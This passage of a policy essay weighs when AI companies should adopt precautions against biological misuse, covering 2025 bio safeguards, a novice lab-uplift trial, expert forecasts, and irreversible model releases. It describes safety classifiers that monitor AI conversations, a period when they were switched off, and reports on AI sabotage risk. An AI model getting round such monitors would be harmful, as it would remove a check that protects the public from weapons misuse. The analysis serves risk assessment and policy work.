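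Helen also has to consider how long the study takes. If the disaster could happen in the meantime, she can pay for the programme while she waits and cancel it if the results are reassuring. This works only if cancelling would save most of the later costs.

### Safeguards for a capability nobody could rule out

AI companies faced a similar decision about biological weapons in 2025. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), explains that companies could previously point out that their models did worse than experts on biology tests. Then OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The result removed a reason for reassurance, but it didn't show that a novice with an AI model could do the laboratory work.

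In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, even though it hadn't determined that the model needed them. Its policy requires such safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, or if Anthropic hasn't established that the model is far enough below that level. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous material. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

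Two months later, OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT agent, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give a novice meaningful help. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025).

Rough numbers suggest that these decisions were reasonable. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that AI able to help many more science graduates with both laboratory work and planning could raise the yearly probability that one person or a very small group causes an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. It puts the additional harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion.

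Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards cost $500 million a year and remove half of that additional risk. They would be worth having if the chance that the model had this capability was above 0.5 / (0.5 × 100), or 1%. A company that can't rule out the capability would normally give it a higher probability. If the additional harm were $10 billion a year instead of $100 billion, the break-even point would rise to 10%, and the decision would be much less obvious.

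Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so a company that counted only its own losses would need a much higher probability of harm to justify the cost of the safeguards.

### The novice trial

Between June and August 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet. The others could also use leading AI models, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers turned off.

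Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and so few people succeeded that the trial was a weak test. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. At the rates they found, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

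The AI group generally got further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the results for all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Together, the results are fairly good evidence against a very large benefit but much weaker evidence against a modest one.

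Suppose two people consider only two possibilities, that AI left the success rate at about 7% or raised it to about 12%. If the first person thought these equally likely, 4 successes among 77 people should lower their credence in the improvement from 50% to about 13%. If the second person started at 20%, their credence should drop to about 4%. If safeguards against an improvement of that size are worth keeping whenever its probability is above 1%, both people should keep them. If the threshold is 10%, only the second person should now favour removing them, at least for those models.

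The Forecasting Research Institute recorded predictions before the results were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what share of each group would complete the core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
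| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All these medians were too high, especially for the AI group. By contrast, experts had underestimated AI's test scores. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but o3 had already done so by April 2025. A simple correction, such as assuming that experts always underestimate AI, would have made the forecasts of the trial worse.

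Learning the results only slightly changed estimates of the wider danger. Parry and colleagues asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also said their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That could change a decision about a measure that breaks even at 0.5%, but not about one that breaks even at 0.1% or 2%. The first trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, so a repeat could easily be worth the money if the results might change an expensive policy.

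The trial's slowness was a bigger problem than its price. Setting it up took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it ran. Hong and colleagues published their results about nine months after Anthropic had to decide about Claude Opus 4.

The models have since improved. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models made important mistakes that 2026 models don't make. They think a new trial could find a larger benefit. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon.

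The trial therefore doesn't show that the companies were wrong to act in 2025. The safeguards may have prevented little misuse by novices at first, but the companies gained more than a year of experience with them before Anthropic judged that its models had the capability. Righetti recommends developing safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because they take months to build and companies can use the time to reduce mistaken refusals.

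But nobody can ever completely rule out a dangerous capability, so being unable to rule one out can't be a sufficient reason for every precaution. It was a good reason for safeguards because they were a fairly small burden and Anthropic could remove them. Anthropic made a similar choice about AI's ability to do AI research when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. A certain level of capability was becoming hard to rule out, so Anthropic committed to writing reports on the risk of sabotage by later, more capable models, and it published one in February 2026. Writing a report takes little work, but stopping development would be a vastly greater burden and would need a correspondingly higher probability of danger or a larger expected benefit.

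### When the loss and the effect are uncertain too

The break-even rule requires three numbers besides the probability, and they may be just as hard to estimate. Righetti thought an epidemic of the kind he studied could kill between 100,000 and 10 million people, a hundredfold range. He put its yearly probability with highly capable AI between 0.15% and about 13%, a range of about 85-fold. Better forecasts of whether an attack will happen would still leave much of the uncertainty about the expected harm.

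The effect of safeguards is also uncertain. In the institute's earlier study, the median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented people from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these precautions would remove almost 90% of the increase. These figures are forecasts, not measurements, and they don't show how much the AI safeguards would achieve alone.

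Safeguards also have to be switched on. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters had been missing from some of the company's work with contractors for 11 months. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). This shows that Anthropic detected some worrying use, but not how much it missed. Because these people were scientists, a trial with novices is weak evidence of how much AI could have helped them.

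The effect of measures against losing control of AI is even harder to estimate. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that companies already try to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions. To work out how much risk a new rule would remove, a government has to estimate what companies would do without it.

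These doubts can undermine a decision that looked easy. The $200 million programme broke even at a probability of 0.04% because it halved the risk of a $1 trillion loss. If the loss is only $100 billion and the programme removes only 5% of the risk, it breaks even at 4%, well inside the range from 0.1% to 10%. People should vary all the inputs before deciding that a better probability estimate would be useless. Assuming the worst about every input at once would be too strict, but it shows which ones matter.

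Sometimes it is easier to make a precaution less disruptive than to estimate the risk more accurately. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology conversations its safeguards blocked by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work such as virology. If the safeguards still stop most dangerous use, they are now worth having at a much lower probability of misuse than before.

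The rule is least reliable when the loss is enormous. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each makes the loss from extinction $80 quadrillion. A $1 billion measure that removes 1% of the risk breaks even if the probability of extinction is about one in 800,000. If the loss also includes a million times as many future people, the break-even probability falls to about one in 800 billion.

At that point the cost hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether the measure reduces the risk at all. A measure could lower the risk from one source by one in a trillion and raise it from another by two in a trillion, and nobody could tell. A government could also find thousands of other measures that pass the same test, and it can't afford them all. These are strong reasons to distrust arguments that rely on tiny probabilities, but much weaker reasons to ignore a risk that reasonable people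 put at 1%, especially when a measure has a clear way of reducing it.

### Policies that don't need the number

Some measures are worth taking whatever the probability, because they have other benefits. If those benefits are worth *B*, the rule becomes

*p* > (*C* − *B*) / (*rL*).

When *B* is greater than *C*, the measure is worthwhile even if the risk is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such policies to governments. Monitoring for new diseases, for example, helps against natural outbreaks as well as attacks. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes attacks harder even for people who don't use AI. Officials who disagree about AI can support both measures, as long as neither makes things worse if the danger from AI is high.

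But the biology classifiers would probably fail this test. They have few other benefits and inconvenience legitimate scientists, so they would be a waste if the risk were negligible. A company that adopted only measures with enough other benefits would have released Claude Opus 4 without the classifiers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private decision makers, so their argument doesn't rule out the companies' decision. A government deciding whether to require such classifiers would still need some view of the risk.

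Other proposals require a numerical estimate. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers estimate the risks of their models and that regulators compare the results with a limit set in advance. If the limit were a 0.5% yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti's range for highly capable AI would extend well above and below it. The regulator would then need another rule, such as requiring the developer to show that the risk is below the limit. Touzet and colleagues point out that industries such as nuclear power also require guarantees against unacceptable events, and that these guarantees don't depend on a probability. They argue that current AI systems are too opaque to provide strong guarantees of this kind.

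The estimate matters most when a decision can't be reversed. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year while companies continue to release models. That plan depends on companies being able to strengthen their safeguards if a trial finds a problem, but a company can't take back a model once it has let anyone download it.

Suppose such a release would bring $10 billion in benefits but cause a $150 billion loss if the model turned out to be dangerous. Waiting for a conclusive trial would cost $1 billion. If the chance that the model is dangerous is 5%, releasing it now has an expected value of $2.5 billion, while waiting and releasing it only if it is safe has an expected value of $8.5 billion. If the chance is 0.5%, releasing it now is slightly better, at $9.25 billion compared with $8.95 billion. Waiting becomes the better choice above about 0.7%, so someone who puts the chance at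 0.5% should disagree with someone who puts it at 5% about whether to wait.
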